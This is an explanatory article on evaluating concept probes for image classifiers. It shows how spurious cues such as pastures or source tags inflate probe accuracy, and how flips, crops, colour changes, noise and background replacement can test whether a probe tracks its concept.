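# Testing concept probes with image augmentations

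## What a concept probe is and why its accuracy can mislead

A concept probe is a small classifier that detects a human-understandable concept, such as "horse", from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents and to build other tools, such as measures of how strongly a concept influences a prediction. Both uses assume that a probe labeled "horse" responds to horses. The usual evidence for this is the probe's accuracy on held-out images, but that evidence is weak. One way to supplement it is to change the images while keeping the horse, for example by mirroring them, adding noise or swapping the background, and check whether the probe's output stays the same.

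### From an image to a concept score

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer computes for an image are the image's activations at that layer. In a convolutional network, they form a stack of small grids called channels, each of which holds one learned filter's responses at coarsely spaced positions across the image. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 channels near its end, each a 7 by 7 grid when the input is the standard 224 by 224 pixels, for a total of 100,352 activations per image.

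To build a probe for "horse", a researcher collects some images with a horse and some without, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Such a classifier gives every activation a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

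concept score = v · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, v is the list of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The probe predicts "horse present" if the score is above zero and "horse absent" if it is below. Training usually uses logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability (a score of zero becomes one half) and adjusts v and b to give the correct labels high probabilities.

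Geometrically, each image is a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary. The list v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the horse side. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named this direction the concept activation vector, or CAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Doubling both v and b doubles every score but doesn't change any classification, so researchers commonly scale v to length one and treat only its direction as meaningful.

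Probes on convolutional networks come in two forms. Kim and colleagues flattened the stack of grids into one long vector, which gives each channel a separate weight at each position. With c for the channel and h and w for the row and column of the grid, the flattened probe computes:

concept score = Σ_c Σ_h Σ_w v(c,h,w) · z(c,h,w) + b

This form can give the texture of a mane one weight at the upper left of the picture and a different weight at the lower right. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that CAVs do encode position, so training images with stripes on the right can yield a direction for "stripes on the right" when the researcher wanted one for "stripes".

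The pooled probe first sums each channel over all positions and then uses one weight per channel:

s(c) = Σ_h Σ_w z(c,h,w)

concept score = Σ_c α(c) · s(c) + b

On the ResNet50 layer above, the pooled probe has 2,048 weights and the flattened probe has 100,352. The sums do not change if a pattern of activations moves across the grid, so the pooled probe is also called "translation-invariant". It is invariant only to shifts in the activations, however. Moving the horse within the photograph may not shift the activations in exactly the same way, because a convolutional network processes the borders of an image differently from its middle.

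### Why many directions fit the same images

Probes are usually trained on few images, often about 50 of each kind. Suppose a researcher wants 50 horse images to score exactly +1 and 50 other images to score exactly −1. For the flattened probe, that gives 100 equations in 100,353 unknowns (the weights and the bias). Unless the activations of some images happen to be combinations of the others, the equations have a family of solutions with 100,253 dimensions. The labels don't have to be right, so a perfect separation exists even if they are shuffled at random. The pooled probe has far fewer unknowns, but 2,049 is still many more than the 100 equations.

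The central work on testing probes with image changes is the preprint *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025). In its experiments, logistic regression sorted every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a randomly chosen set of images also produces a concept activation vector (CAV).

When many directions fit the data, the training procedure partly determines which one the researcher gets. On separable data, with no penalty on large weights, logistic regression's loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite best solution. Plain stochastic gradient descent gradually moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, while Adam, another common optimiser, arrives at markedly different weights from the same images.

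A CAV also depends on the choice of images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept images fixed, redrew the random images that served as negatives, and got a different CAV each time. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so this variation is easy to reduce by adding more of them. But adding negatives only brings the CAV closer to a limiting direction, which itself depends on where the images come from. If nearly every horse in the collection stands on grass, that direction can reflect grass as well as horses.

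Testing on new images rules out pure memorisation, because a direction that only fits shuffled labels will be right about half the time on images outside the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a related safeguard for probes on language models. They also trained the probe on random labels, and trusted it only if it did well on the real task and badly on the random one. Neither check detects a probe that identifies horses by the grass around them. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between grass and "horse" as well, so a probe that only detects grass would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

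### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the concept in the data but is not part of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the example of horses. Most horse photographs show a pasture, so a probe can do well by detecting pasture, but it will then fail on a horse on a beach. Held-out test images normally come from the same collection and also show pastures, so they do not expose the failure.

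A classifier can even rely on text in the corner of a picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier with excellent test accuracy on "horse" and found that it relied heavily on a source tag, a line of text that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset. Removing the tag sharply weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Their classifier used hand-designed image features and was not a probe on a network's activations, but a linear probe trained on the same pictures could also learn to rely on the tag.

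Linear classifiers can also put weight on features that do not predict the concept. Suppose one channel responds to both horses and bright light, and a second channel responds only to bright light. Subtracting the second from the first gives a cleaner score, so the classifier learns to do this, and the CAV then points partly towards darkness. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Navigating Neural Space*, using datasets where they controlled the concept themselves, for example by stamping a timestamp onto skin photographs. They had each image with and without the concept, so they could compute the true direction of the change. CAVs from a standard classifier separated the two groups better than a simple difference of averages did but pointed less accurately along the true direction, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that its direction is right.

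(A further gap lies between the probe and the network. As *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out, a probe may read a concept from a layer although the network makes no use of it in its predictions. No test of the probe alone can settle that.)

### The false-positive experiment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on images without the concept to see how much of a typical probe's accuracy could come from spurious cues.

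Their images came from Broden, a collection that Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets in *Network Dissection* (2017). It has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and the object labels mark individual pixels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object concepts that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area, which left 148, including "building", "dog" and "car". They took activations from a late block of a ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

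For the concept "horse", the procedure first trains an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. It then runs this probe on more images without horses until it has collected 50 that the probe wrongly classifies as horses. Next, it trains a second probe, using these 50 false positives in place of the horse images and the same 50 negatives as before. The second probe is therefore never trained on an image labeled as containing a horse. Finally, the procedure tests both probes on the same new images, 100 with a horse and 100 without, so guessing would score 50%.

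Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes reached 81% and the false-positive probes 74%. The two probes for each concept also had similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). That is higher than the cosine between any two different concepts in the researchers' list. For comparison, they cite the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two things found in the same room, at 0.44, though "countertop" and "toilet" reach 0.535.

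They then removed the shared part by subtracting from the first CAV its component along the second, and generated synthetic images that activate each direction. For "car", the images for the original direction showed vegetation and stretches of road, which largely faded after the subtraction.

The accuracy result is the more reliable one. A researcher who saw only "74%" would have little reason to suspect that the probe was trained without any positive examples, since the figure is not far below the 80 to 95% that Nicolson and colleagues give as the usual range for such classifiers. So an accuracy this high doesn't show that a probe detects its concept. The result also doesn't show that cues supply 74 of the 81 points. A horse and its pasture are partly redundant evidence, so a probe that uses both may gain little accuracy from adding one to the other.

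The cosine of 0.62 needs more caution, because the procedure itself produces some of the overlap. The false positives were selected for being on the positive side of the first probe's boundary, and the shared negatives are all on the other side, since the first probe separated its training images perfectly. The first CAV therefore already solves the second probe's training problem perfectly, so the second CAV is likely to point partly in the same direction. A useful baseline would be to train a probe on shuffled labels, collect its "false positives" and train a second probe on those. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.62 reflects cues.

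It is also unclear how much of what the second probe learned is spurious in the everyday sense. The false positives for "building" point to sky and those for "car" to roads, which are surroundings. Those for "dog" seem to share features of living animals, such as fur and four legs, which are part of the dog even though they are not enough to make something a dog. Bau and colleagues also note that some images in Broden lack some kinds of label, so an image without a "horse" label may contain an unmarked horse, and a search for false positives would tend to collect such images.

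All this evidence comes from one layer of one network, with 50 images of each kind, but it is enough to show that evaluating a probe requires another measure alongside accuracy.

### A check that needs no new labels

Let p(x) be the true answer for an image x: 1 if it contains a horse, 0 if it does not. Let T be a change to the image, such as mirroring it left to right. A mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse, and a mirrored photograph of an empty field does not gain one. For every image, then,

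p(x) = p(T(x))

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues base their augmentation robustness score on this condition. The score measures how far the activations move along the CAV when the image is changed. If the change doesn't affect whether the concept is present, a probe that tracks the concept should classify both versions the same way. If the classifications differ, one of them must be wrong. A researcher can detect this error without labeling either version, but can't tell which classification is wrong.

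How much the check reveals depends on the transformation T. A horse probe that actually detects pasture will probably pass when T mirrors the image, because the grass is still there. The probe's score should drop if T instead puts the same horse on a beach.

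## Choosing image changes that leave the concept intact

Whether a change leaves a concept intact depends on the concept. Mirroring a photograph preserves "horse" but not "horse facing left". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore define the permitted transformations separately for each concept and require the changed image to be realistic and in the same domain as the original. They tested their object probes with horizontal flips, grayscale, Gaussian noise and random backgrounds. These changes suit "car" or "dog", but not all of them would suit the colours and textures also labelled in Broden.

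No change is safe for every concept, because every change alters some property of the image that can itself be a concept. Blurring preserves most objects but turns a sharp picture into an example of "blurry photograph". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention "grayscaled image" as a possible concept, and converting a colour photograph to grayscale creates an example of it. The conversion also removes any red, so an accurate probe for "red" should change its output. A researcher who overlooks this will count the change as instability and mark down a good probe.

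### Matching the change to the concept

The table applies the definition of a concept-preserving change to one example of each common kind of concept. The entries follow from what the concepts mean, not from experiments. "Mostly" marks cases that a researcher should check on the actual images.

| Change | Object ("horse") | Part ("wheel") | Colour ("red") | Texture ("striped") | Scene ("beach") | Spatial relation ("cup left of plate") | Written text ("EXIT") |
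|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Yes | Yes, unless the side matters ("left hand") | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: left and right swap | No: the letters are mirrored |
| Rotation by about 10° | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by 90° or 180° | Mostly: looks unnatural | Mostly | Yes | Yes, unless direction matters | Mostly: the sky is in the wrong place | No: "left of" becomes "above", "below" or "right of" | Mostly: harder to read |
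| Crop | Only if enough of the object remains | Only if the part remains | Only if a red area remains | Mostly: a patch is enough | Mostly: may leave a single object | Only if both objects remain | Only if all letters remain |
| Shrinking | Mostly: needs enough pixels | Mostly: fails sooner than the object | Yes | Mostly: fine stripes merge | Yes | Mostly | Mostly: thin strokes vanish early |
| Grayscale | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly: fails if the stripes differ only in hue | Mostly | Yes | Mostly: fails if letters and background are equally bright |
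| Hue shift | Mostly: can look unnatural | Mostly | No | Yes | Mostly: a green sky is odd | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness shift | Mostly: fails at extremes | Mostly | Mostly: dark red turns black | Mostly | Mostly: day can look like night | Mostly | Mostly |
| Noise | Mostly: fails when strong | Mostly: fails sooner | Mostly | Mostly: noise adds a texture of its own | Yes, unless very strong | Mostly | Mostly: small letters fail early |
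| Blur | Mostly: fails when strong | Mostly: fails sooner | Yes | Mostly: fine patterns vanish early | Yes, unless very strong | Mostly | Mostly: small letters fail early |

Which changes leave a concept intact depends on how the concept is defined. If "written text" means writing of any kind, a mirrored exit sign still counts, but if it means the word "EXIT", it does not. A quarter turn keeps an image striped but makes vertical stripes horizontal. Writing the definition down before choosing any changes helps researchers avoid adjusting it after they see the results.

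An image change must also not add the concept to images that lack it. A crop can remove a horse but cannot add one, so a researcher can freely crop the negative images for "horse". A hue shift can turn a red car blue or a blue car red, so it can either remove or add the concept "red".

Tests of other vision systems involve the same choice. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) test object detectors by comparing the boxes each detector draws on several altered copies of an image. The boxes should stay in the same place, so the researchers change only properties such as the apparent weather and never crop or shear the picture. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tests concept-based explanations with noise and with rotations of 10 and 180 degrees, chosen because they should affect how a network recognises materials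 and spatial orientation. These changes are a reasonable stress test for an explanation, but a failure would be hard to interpret for a probe that detects a material or an orientation, because the change may have altered the concept itself.

### When a crop removes the concept

Cropping keeps a rectangle of the image and usually enlarges it to the network's input size. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes the random resized crop, the version that most vision models train on. The crop's width-to-height ratio is between 3:4 and 4:3. Its area is between 8% and 100% of the image, with every value equally likely, so about 24% of crops keep less than 30% of the image.

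Small objects are especially easy to lose. The smallest concepts that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues allowed cover about 1% of the image, or 22 by 22 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. If an object of this size and a square crop with half the image's area are each placed at random within the frame, the crop contains the whole object 45% of the time and misses it completely 27% of the time.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how far one can crop an image before its label stops fitting. They tested six widely used networks trained on ImageNet on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes, keeping 8% was enough to recognise the class, while for others the fall began at around 50%. The fragile classes were largely the same across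 the six networks, and colour changes and blanked-out patches produced similar differences between classes.

A network's accuracy only indirectly measures whether the concept is still in the picture. A network that relies on pasture may classify a crop of only grass as "horse", and it may also misclassify a crop that people find easy. These percentages also refer to the share of the image kept, which can differ greatly from the share of the object kept. They show that one crop size will not suit every concept, but they can't be used to set the limit for a particular concept.

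In the same work, Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet50 with increasingly strong random crops. Its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Part of their explanation was that some crops no longer show the labeled object, so the network learns to associate the label with whatever remains. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found similar uneven effects with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that doesn't change the images.

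Later work found that the problem was smaller than first measured. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures contain several objects or fit several class names. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with human-checked labels that allow more than one correct answer. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, the average drop shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. In their own runs, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

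Some of the damage was real, since 37 classes still lost more than 4 points with the corrected labels, down from 83 with the original ones, though none lost more than 11. Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of this to crops that make two classes look alike. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, and a crop of someone in an academic gown may show only the mortarboard, the flat graduation cap. The network then tends to label a wheel as "car". Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, but this didn't help. Kirichenko's group instead weakened cropping for the classes the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". This raised accuracy on the 50 affected classes from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered average accuracy by about 0.1 points.

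*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the question to training methods that mix two images, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a method that reduces the differences between classes on five datasets. Mixed images are a poor choice for testing a probe because they can lack a clear correct answer to compare its verdicts with. For example, an image of a half-transparent horse laid over a boat has no clear yes-or-no answer for "horse".

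These training results are useful for probe testing because of the mechanism that still held after the correction: a crop can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of one of its parts or of something that usually appears with it. The results do not measure how probes respond to crops.

### A crop rule based on the object's mask

Where the dataset marks which pixels belong to the object, a researcher can check each crop automatically:

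share kept = object pixels inside the crop / object pixels in the whole image

The researcher sets a minimum share in advance and discards any crop below it. The 80% minimum in the example is illustrative, not an established standard.

Suppose the horse covers 9,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A 150 by 150 crop has 22,500 pixels, or about 45% of the image. A crop with 7,650 horse pixels keeps 7,650 / 9,000 = 85% of the horse and passes. Another crop with 3,600 horse pixels keeps 40% of the horse and fails, although it is the same size.

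The crop that passes is also a useful test of spurious cues. It keeps 85% of the horse but only 36% of the background (14,850 of 41,176 pixels). This leaves less pasture for a probe to rely on, unless the remaining background is all grass.

Applying the rule takes some judgment. The missing 15% could be the horse's head, and a crop without the head may be much harder to recognise than one without the hind legs. For a part such as "wheel", the mask has to cover only the wheel, not the whole car. If a picture shows two horses of equal size, a crop around one keeps only half of the horse pixels but still plainly shows a horse, so the researcher should calculate the share for each horse separately where the masks allow it.

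A high minimum also excludes close-ups. If the horse covers 30,000 pixels, 80% of it is 24,000, which cannot fit into a 22,500-pixel crop. The test then covers mainly horses that appear smaller in the image, and the researcher should report how many images the minimum excluded. Scenes such as "beach" have no comparable outline, so people have to judge whether the crop still shows the scene.

Cropping an image and enlarging the crop also makes the object larger in the frame. In the example, the horse grows from 18% to 34% of the picture. A pooled probe adds up activations over all positions, so its score may rise simply because the horse occupies more of them. To separate the two effects, the researcher can shrink the crop back to its original scale and place it on a plain canvas, though this introduces an unnatural border.

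### Colour changes

Grayscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value. A common formula is:

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Converting an image to grayscale destroys the concept "red". With values from 0 to 255, a red pixel of (200, 0, 0) and a green pixel of (0, 102, 0) both get a brightness of 60, so no probe can distinguish them after the conversion.

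Removing colour is a fair test for "car", because cars come in many colours and people recognise them easily in black-and-white photographs. It is also a fair test for "horse", because it removes the green of the pasture but leaves the animal's shape. However, the blades of grass remain visible, so a probe could still pass by detecting the texture of grass instead of its colour.

Many concepts, such as "ripe tomato" and "autumn forest", fall between "car" and "red". Colour helps people recognise them, and without it some pictures become ambiguous while others stay clear. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar variation in training, where random colour changes often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. For concepts that depend partly on colour, the researcher should either leave out the colour change or ask people which of the converted pictures still show the concept.

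A hue shift moves every colour around the colour wheel by the same amount. This keeps the concept "car" intact, but it can produce a blue horse under a green sky. For objects with a typical colour, grayscale is usually safer, since real photographs of horses are sometimes black and white but rarely show a blue horse.

### How strong a change may be

Noise, blur, brightness shifts and rotation can be applied at different strengths. Almost any probe may pass at the weakest settings, while the strongest settings remove the concept from the image. A researcher should therefore test several strengths, up to the point where people begin to miss the concept, and report the result at each one.

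*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for finding that point. The researchers showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. For each of eight changes, including noise, blur and colour shifts, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, which prevented people from answering from memory.

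The settings of an image editor are a poor scale for such a limit, because the same setting affects pictures differently. Extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead measured the visible damage to each picture with an existing image-quality score called visual information fidelity, or VIF:

visible change = 1 − VIF

VIF equals 1 when the changed picture is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the quality drops. They set the visible change to 0 if the edit is invisible or improves the picture. They then sorted the image pairs by visible change, grouped them, and looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

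For "car" on ImageNet pictures, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour jitter, a random mixture of colour changes. People could still recognise cars through heavy blur but began to make mistakes at a much lower level of colour jitter, so a strong colour change can make an object harder to recognise even if it comes in many colours.

Hu and colleagues calculated a second limit from how consistent people's answers were between the changed images and the originals. This is closer to the check on a probe, which also compares two verdicts. The second limit was only 0.28 for contrast, but for frost it was 0.91, higher than the first limit of 0.84. A cautious researcher can use the lower of the two limits.

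The limits apply only to the concept and the kind of images that people judged. When Hu and colleagues repeated the study with CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60. The results were stable within ImageNet, where random subsets with 60% of the images gave matching curves. Ready-made collections of damaged images are not a substitute for measuring the limits. The strengths in ImageNet-C, a common benchmark with five fixed strengths per change, stopped short of the human limit for noise, blur and frost and exceeded it for brightness.

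The method has two weaknesses for testing probes. First, a limit based on a statistically significant drop depends on the amount of data, so a researcher running a small study can miss a real drop and set the limit too high. Second, VIF suits changes such as noise, blur and contrast, but not flips, rotations or crops. For those, the researcher can measure the change by the angle or by the share of the object kept, and ask people the same question.

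Most projects can run a modest version. The researcher takes pictures with and without the concept, changes them at perhaps five strengths, and asks people whether the concept is present, showing each person only one version of a picture. With 100 independent answers at each strength and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error for a difference between two strengths is about 6 percentage points. Detecting smaller drops takes more answers. People should also have as much time as they want, because the aim is to find out whether the concept is still in the picture at all. Hu and colleagues used brief glimpses to make their comparison with machines fair.

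### Separating unnatural images from lost cues

A change can preserve the concept and still produce a picture unlike anything in the network's or the probe's training data. For example, Balestriero and colleagues note that photos rarely show boats upside down. An upside-down boat is still a boat, but the network's activations for it may be unlike any used to train a probe on ordinary boats. The probe's score may therefore fall even if the probe does not rely on a spurious cue such as water.

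Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel picture by even 10 degrees leaves four empty triangles at the corners, which are often black and together fill about 7% of the frame. Cropping to the largest upright square without empty corners removes them but leaves only 193 by 193 pixels. The picture then loses 26% of its area, so the crop rule applies to the rotation too.

To test whether a side effect of the rotation made the score fall, the researcher can reproduce that side effect without rotating the picture. For example, the researcher can paint the same black triangles onto the unrotated picture. If the score falls by as much as it did after the rotation, the triangles are probably responsible. For the version without black corners, the researcher should compare the rotated square with an unrotated square of the same size from the middle of the picture.

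Comparing pictures that contain a suspected cue with pictures that don't helps to test whether a probe relies on it. Suppose a "horse" probe gives lower scores after grayscale conversion, and the researcher suspects that it relies on green grass. The mean score falls from 2.0 to 0.8 for horses in pastures, and from 1.8 to 1.6 for horses in stables. A general reaction to grayscale pictures would explain a drop of about 0.2 in both groups. The extra drop of 1.0 in the pasture group suggests that the probe relies on the green grass.

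The two groups may differ in other ways (the horses in pastures may be further from the camera, for example), so pictures without horses provide a second check. If the probe relies on green, its score should also fall when an empty pasture loses its colour, but hardly change for a kitchen with no green. If the kitchen's score falls just as far, the probe is more likely reacting to grayscale pictures in general.

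## Replacing the background and removing the object

In background replacement, the researcher cuts a horse out of its pasture, pastes it into an office and compares the concept scores of the two images. The horse's pixels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the new surroundings or from flaws in the editing. Comparing separate photographs of horses in pastures and in stables is less controlled, because the two groups may differ in more than the setting. Flips, noise and grayscale leave most of the pasture in the picture, so replacement is the most direct test for object concepts, whose likely spurious cues are mostly in the background.

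Background cues can be strong. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained classifiers on pictures with the object covered up. The classifiers were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. Networks trained on ordinary images also learn to use the surroundings. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with plausible scenery. Six standard networks, choosing among 1,000 classes, still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

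### Making the composite

The researcher first needs a mask of the horse. With m = 1 on the horse and m = 0 everywhere else, each pixel of the composite is:

new pixel = m × original pixel + (1 − m) × background pixel

If the image collection has no masks, a segmentation model can produce them. Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an older algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings inside a rough box, and removed the bad masks from their test set by hand. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network to separate foreground from background. Labeling patches in a few hundred images was enough to train it.

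The new background must not contain the concept. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, takes its backgrounds from a large collection of scene photographs and keeps only those without detectable objects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used random images without the concept. For "horse", these can include an empty pasture, so a researcher who suspects that the probe relies on pasture should choose backgrounds without any.

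The object should keep its original position and size, because moving or enlarging it could change the probe's score by itself.

Finally, someone has to look at the results and check that the horse is complete and recognisable, with no second horse behind it. The rating instructions in *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), a dataset of edited images, can serve as a checklist for the rest. They give the lowest of three grades to pictures with mismatched lighting, wrong depth, a broken horizon or visible seams, and they include a separate grade for whether the main subject has stayed the same.

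The images without horses also need to be composites, made by pasting cows, chairs or other objects onto the same backgrounds. If the researcher leaves them as ordinary photographs, only the horse images will be composites, and a general response to composites will look like a response to horses.

### Hard accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images with their backgrounds replaced by random ones that lack the concept. Guessing still gives 50% on a balanced test set. If a probe relies on the background, its hard accuracy should be well below its normal accuracy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a clear drop for most of the probe types they tested.

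They describe the measure as a simplified version of worst-group accuracy, which they take from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test images are grouped by label and cue.

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. A ResNet50 trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average was still high because it weighted each group by its share of the training set, where the mismatched groups were rare.

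Hard accuracy needs no labels for the cue, so it can be used when the cue is unknown. However, it averages over the sampled backgrounds. Suppose a probe recognises 90% of the horses pasted into parks and 30% of those pasted into rooms. With equal numbers of both, it recognises 60% overall, which doesn't show that most of the failures are in rooms. Sorting the backgrounds into a few broad kinds and reporting accuracy for each gives much of the information that worst-group accuracy provides.

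The choice of backgrounds also affects the overall figure. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into scenes that were more or less related to them, and measured relatedness by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the object and scene classes. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower in the least related scenes than in the most related ones. For a minority of scenes, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related. Two researchers can therefore get different hard accuracies for the same probe because one used less related backgrounds, so they should publish their list of backgrounds.

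### What the editing itself can change

A composite can lower the score even if the probe ignores the background. The most common cause is a poor mask, which may cut off the horse's legs and so remove part of the concept, or include a rim of the original pasture that then appears in the new office scene. Even a rim two pixels wide around a square object of 95 by 95 pixels contains 776 pixels, or about 9% of the object's area. The percentage would be higher for a horse of the same area because its outline is longer.

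Shrinking the mask slightly removes the rim but can also remove thin parts such as the tail. Another remedy is to soften the cut by letting m fall gradually from 1 to 0 at the edge. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) measures the effect of this softening on ten image networks in a retrieval task, where each network has to find matching objects with the background hidden. Softening the edge changed the result by only 1.2 percentage points and did not change the ranking of the networks.

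The choice of background fill mattered more. With a blurred background instead of plain grey, the two strongest self-supervised networks kept 9 to 12 percentage points more of their full performance. The gain vanished when the fill had the same colours in scrambled positions, so a blurred background is apparently not neutral, because the networks were still using the layout of the scene.

Lighting and scale are harder to repair. A horse photographed in evening sun looks wrong under office lights, and a horse that looked the right size in a field may end up smaller than a desk. Bersch and colleagues found that the decline with unrelated scenes remained after they controlled statistically for the object's position and size and for visible jumps at the cut edge. But they could not fully separate the effect of an unrelated scene from the effect of the object looking out of place.

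A new background may also contain an unlabeled horse, since Broden's labels are incomplete. If the probe responds to that horse, the test wrongly counts the response as a detection of the pasted one. This makes a poor probe look better, whereas rims and bad lighting usually make a good probe look worse.

### Pasting onto another background of the same kind

Xiao and colleagues designed a control for the editing. They made two sets of composites from the same objects. In one, called Mixed-Same, each object went onto a background from another picture of its own class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, Mixed-Rand, the background came from a random class. Both sets had been through the same cutting and pasting, so they measured reliance on the background as:

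background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the new background is of the right kind, and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, where it is random. Only the 6.0-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand counts as reliance on the background. Without Mixed-Same as a control, the estimate would have been 19.9 points, including the 13.9 that the network loses even when the new background is of the right kind. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on just the nine classes.

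To control for the effects of editing when testing a horse probe, the researcher pastes each horse once onto a different pasture and once onto a random scene, then compares the two sets. Hard accuracy doesn't include this control, so a drop from normal to hard accuracy combines the effects of editing and of the probe's reliance on the background.

Even with this control, part of the gap can come from the editing, because the same flaw can matter more in one set than in the other. A green rim around the horse and outdoor lighting both fit another pasture but stand out in an office. The control backgrounds also need to share the suspected cue. A background taken from another horse picture might show a stable, and the comparison would then provide little evidence about pasture.

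Testing each object on one random background can miss failures too. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. A search through many backgrounds will turn up rare failures, so that figure doesn't describe typical behaviour, but it is a good reason to test each horse on several backgrounds and report the spread as well as the average.

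### Backgrounds from generative editors

Newer tools can generate a background from a text instruction. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a typical pipeline works out the requested scene from the instruction, finds the subject, inverts its mask and has a generative model fill in everything else. Filling a masked area this way is called inpainting. Some pipelines also enlarge and smooth the mask to avoid marks along the outline.

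*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill to repaint the background of each Waterbirds image four times, with two prompts for water scenes and two for land. The paper uses these images for training, but they would also suit testing a probe. Comparing the two water versions of an image shows how much the probe's score changes when the background cue stays the same and only the details differ. Comparing the water and land versions then shows the effect of the cue.

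A generated scene usually fits the object better than a pasted photograph does, but because the image generator takes the horse as input, it may add a fence, a saddle or a second horse. It may also alter the horse itself. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) treats relighting, which re-renders the subject to match its new scene, as a separate technique from plain compositing and inpainting. Relighting makes the picture look more natural but changes the horse's pixels, which may affect the probe's output for a concept such as "brown". Pasting the original horse back over the generated picture keeps it intact but may leave a seam.

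### Removing the object and keeping the scene

In the opposite test, the researcher removes the horse and leaves the pasture. The concept is now absent, so the probe's score should fall and its verdict should change to "absent". A score that stays high suggests that the probe is responding to a cue in the scene. This test catches a failure that background replacement can miss, because a probe may recognise horses against any background and also respond to empty pastures.

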